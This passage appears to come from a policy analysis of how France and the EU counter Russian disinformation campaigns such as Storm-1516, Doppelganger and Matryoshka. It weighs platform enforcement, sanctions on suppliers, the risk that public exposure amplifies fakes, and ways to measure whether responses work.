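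EDMO also had concerns about how often the platforms removed material. It preferred labels, except in cases of illegal conduct or imminent risk to someone, because unexplained removals add to complaints of censorship and can make martyrs of those responsible. This argument is strong when real people are repeating a false claim, but weaker for a network of fake accounts, because removing them silences nobody and labelling their posts would leave the network free to post again.

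VIGINUM's reports also depend on the platforms' goodwill, because platforms have no legal duty to delete inauthentic accounts, as Roche told deputies in April. The prospect of public criticism gives France some leverage over them during an election campaign, but less between elections, when operators are building up their accounts.

Platforms do not always enforce their own rules well either. Meta says it no longer accepts political advertising in the EU, but Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking organisation, found 181 advertisements that candidates of Fidesz, then the governing party, placed in January 2026. Meta had classified only 19 of them as political. Since it missed about 90 percent of the advertisements from openly declared candidates, it will presumably struggle to detect a foreign advertiser who is trying to hide.

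Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform that fails to reduce systemic risks, which VIGINUM cannot do. Roche supported the act but called its enforcement too little and too late. Brillant said some platforms seemed to prefer litigation to compliance.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. The case concerned misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and researchers' lack of access to data. Better access would help outsiders detect campaigns, but the Commission did not fine X for leaving a foreign network online.

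Dhiver wants the Commission to revise its 2024 election guidelines. She suggested that platforms could freeze their recommendation algorithms during a campaign, or give more prominence to credible sources. A freeze might not have helped in Romania, because Călin Georgescu's promoters exploited the recommendation system TikTok already had.

### The EEAS plan to raise the cost

The EEAS wants to act earlier. In its March 2026 report, it set out a "deterrence playbook", which treats an influence campaign as a supply chain. Somebody pays for the work, contractors organise it, other companies provide hosting, domains, SIM cards and payment services, and only then does a post appear. The EEAS proposes to intervene at each stage:

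- **The organisation.** Sanctions can freeze the assets of sponsors and contractors, and police can arrest those who have committed crimes such as fraud or illegal financing.
- **The infrastructure.** Authorities can seize servers, and companies can refuse hosting, domains or advertising income to anyone under sanctions.
- **The content.** Platforms can remove or demote material that breaks the law or their terms of use.

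Public exposure and education support all three stages. Most of these tools already existed, and the EEAS mainly wants governments to use them together.

The strongest part of the plan is its focus on suppliers. Suppose a contractor earns €200,000 from a campaign but would lose €1 million of other business if the EU sanctioned it. If the chance of sanctions is 5 percent, its expected loss is €50,000 and the work is still profitable. At 30 percent, the expected loss rises to €300,000, and a sensible contractor would refuse. A Moscow company with no European customers or assets might lose very little at either probability. Sanctions should therefore deter a hosting company with European customers more than the organisation that ordered the campaign.

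A supplier may also serve several campaigns. One rented bot network promoted both Matryoshka and the Chinese-aligned Spamouflage, so closing it would have affected both.

By March 2026, the EU had sanctioned more than 200 people and organisations for information manipulation. It listed about 150 under its measures on Ukraine's territorial integrity, more than 50 under those on Russia's destabilising activities, and 12 under those on Belarus.

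Police have had some success against suppliers. In 2025, a European operation dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts, which must have inconvenienced many of its customers, at least for a while. Another operation that year struck the servers of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that overloads websites with traffic.

However, the EEAS mostly reports the number of arrests, sanctions listings and removals. It does not show that fake accounts became more expensive afterwards, or that any campaign shrank because it lost its hosting. It also calls for measures against circumvention and for better implementation so that sanctions cause "real disruption", which suggests that many existing listings have had limited effect.

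Doppelganger is the most encouraging case. The EU sanctioned its operators, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, in July 2023. According to the EEAS, Doppelganger's activity was stable or slightly lower in 2025. It registered fewer copied domains and seems to have given up its usual methods on Meta's platforms, but it also began targeting Hebrew speakers. Storm-1516's sources almost doubled their output that year.

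The sanctions may not explain this difference, even though the EU did not list Dougan until December 2025. The two operations also differ in other ways. Researchers have followed Doppelganger since 2022, and only Storm-1516 attracts much genuine engagement. A sponsor who noticed this might have moved money from Doppelganger to Storm-1516 even without sanctions.

Russia does not appear to have been deterred overall. It planned to spend 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) on state-controlled media in 2026, 7 percent more than in 2025. Lebrun-Damiens put its total annual spending on propaganda at €2 billion or more, compared with €16 million for his own directorate. Most of Russia's money probably goes to open channels such as RT, so these figures are weak evidence of how much it spends on covert work, but they suggest that losing a few hundred domains would matter little to Russia.

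### Storm-1516 after exposure

VIGINUM's count of Storm-1516 operations rose from 77 in its May 2025 report to more than 160 by April 2026, and the rate rose from about four a month to about six. Brillant acknowledged that Storm-1516 had continued despite VIGINUM's reports and the platforms' removals. Three weeks later, Dhiver cited more than 200 "actions" against French interests in two years. She was probably counting differently, because 40 new operations in three weeks would be far above the usual rate.

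The figures show that exposure and removals did not stop Storm-1516, but not whether they reduced the number of operations, because nobody knows how many there would have been otherwise. The responses may have prevented some operations or made no difference. They may even have led to more, since operators who lose a site have a reason to launch another.

The number of operations does not measure their reach. Suppose four operations a month each reached 100,000 real people before the report, and six a month each reached 50,000 afterwards. The number of operations would have risen by half, but the monthly audience would have fallen from 400,000 to 300,000. Comparing reach would require knowing how many real people each operation reached, which VIGINUM cannot see and the platforms do not publish.

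The doubling in detected Storm-1516 operations may partly reflect better detection, but it is still hard to reconcile with successful deterrence. If exposure had persuaded the sponsor that the campaign was no longer worth the money, analysts should by now be finding fewer operations, even with better tools.

### Can exposure help the operators?

Some operators want attention. Matryoshka's operators emailed their own fakes to fact-checkers, and Dhiver has said that the people behind Matryoshka and Storm-1516 want to be talked about. If a government denounces a video that a few hundred real people have watched, half a million people may learn of it.

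A public warning about a fake can mislead more people than the fake itself if some of them remember the claim but forget that it was false. Suppose a fake reaches 10,000 people and 20 percent of them, or 2,000, believe it. If a news report about the fake then reaches 500,000 people and even 1 percent misremember the claim as true, the report misleads another 5,000. But if the fake was on course to reach a million people and mislead 200,000, the same report could be well worth the risk.

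The objection is therefore strongest for small operations that seek publicity. For these, a unit can report the accounts privately and tell the people under attack, without publicizing the video. If it has to publish, it can describe the method without repeating the claim. The objection is much weaker for operations such as Rokh Solis, whose operators pretended to be French and had good reason to avoid attention.

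No one has reliably measured how often warnings about Matryoshka have spread its claims. Its operators evidently think attention from fact-checkers is useful, but they may be wrong, or they may only want press coverage to show their sponsor.

### Good defence or weak attack?

The low visibility of the campaigns officials catch could be a sign that their defences work, but it could also be because nobody wanted to see the campaigns. In April, Sylvie Josserand argued that officials exaggerate the threat, based on an estimate that false information takes up only 0.16 percent of French media time.

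Josserand attributed the estimate to VIGINUM, and Brillant did not recognise it. The title she gave is that of a DITP report, *Lutter efficacement contre les manipulations de l’information* (2025), a review of academic research by the government department for public-service reform. The number appears to come from an older study for the Fondation Descartes, *Comment les Français s'informent-ils sur Internet ?* (2021), in which Cordonier and Brest tracked the browsing of about 2,400 people for 30 days in 2020. Unreliable sources took up 0.16 percent of these people's total time online, which included games, shopping and films, and about 5 percent of their time on news.

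The 5 percent figure is more relevant for judging a threat to political debate. Both figures are averages from before ChatGPT, and a method that classifies whole sources as reliable or unreliable can easily miss a fake video in someone's feed.

Fact-checkers quote much higher numbers. In a study cited by the EFCSN, researchers led by the French organisation Science Feedback searched six platforms for posts on subjects such as Ukraine, health and migration. After weighting the posts by how many people saw them, they classed about 20 percent as misinformation on TikTok, 13 percent on Facebook and 11 percent on X.

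The two studies are compatible. If posts on those subjects made up 1 percent of what someone watched on TikTok, and 20 percent of those posts were misinformation, that misinformation would make up 0.2 percent of the person's viewing. Neither study measured foreign interference, so we can't tell from them how serious that threat is.

Finding out whether campaigns fail because of the response or because they were weak to begin with would require comparing similar campaigns that did and did not face a response. Storm-1516's websites might allow this, because AFNIC suspends those with .fr addresses within about a week but has no power over those ending in .com. If the .com sites stayed online for months and still drew hardly any real visitors, the campaign was weak. If they gradually found an audience that the .fr sites never had time to build, the suspensions were probably working. However,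 the operators might use .com for their better sites, which would distort the comparison.

A randomised test would avoid this problem. VIGINUM cannot report everything at once, so outside election periods it could choose at random which of 40 similar fake sites to report first and which to report a week later. Comparing the two groups' views from genuine visitors over that week would show how many views early reporting prevents. Some known fakes would stay online for a few extra days, but that already happens whenever a unit has a backlog.

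For now, the evidence suggests that most operations have little effect more because they are weak than because the responses work. The EEAS monitors campaigns in more than a hundred countries, few of which have a unit like VIGINUM, and finds that most campaigns attract little genuine engagement. Many also had few real viewers before anyone intervened. Storm-1516 is the important exception, and also the operation that the responses have most clearly failed to stop.
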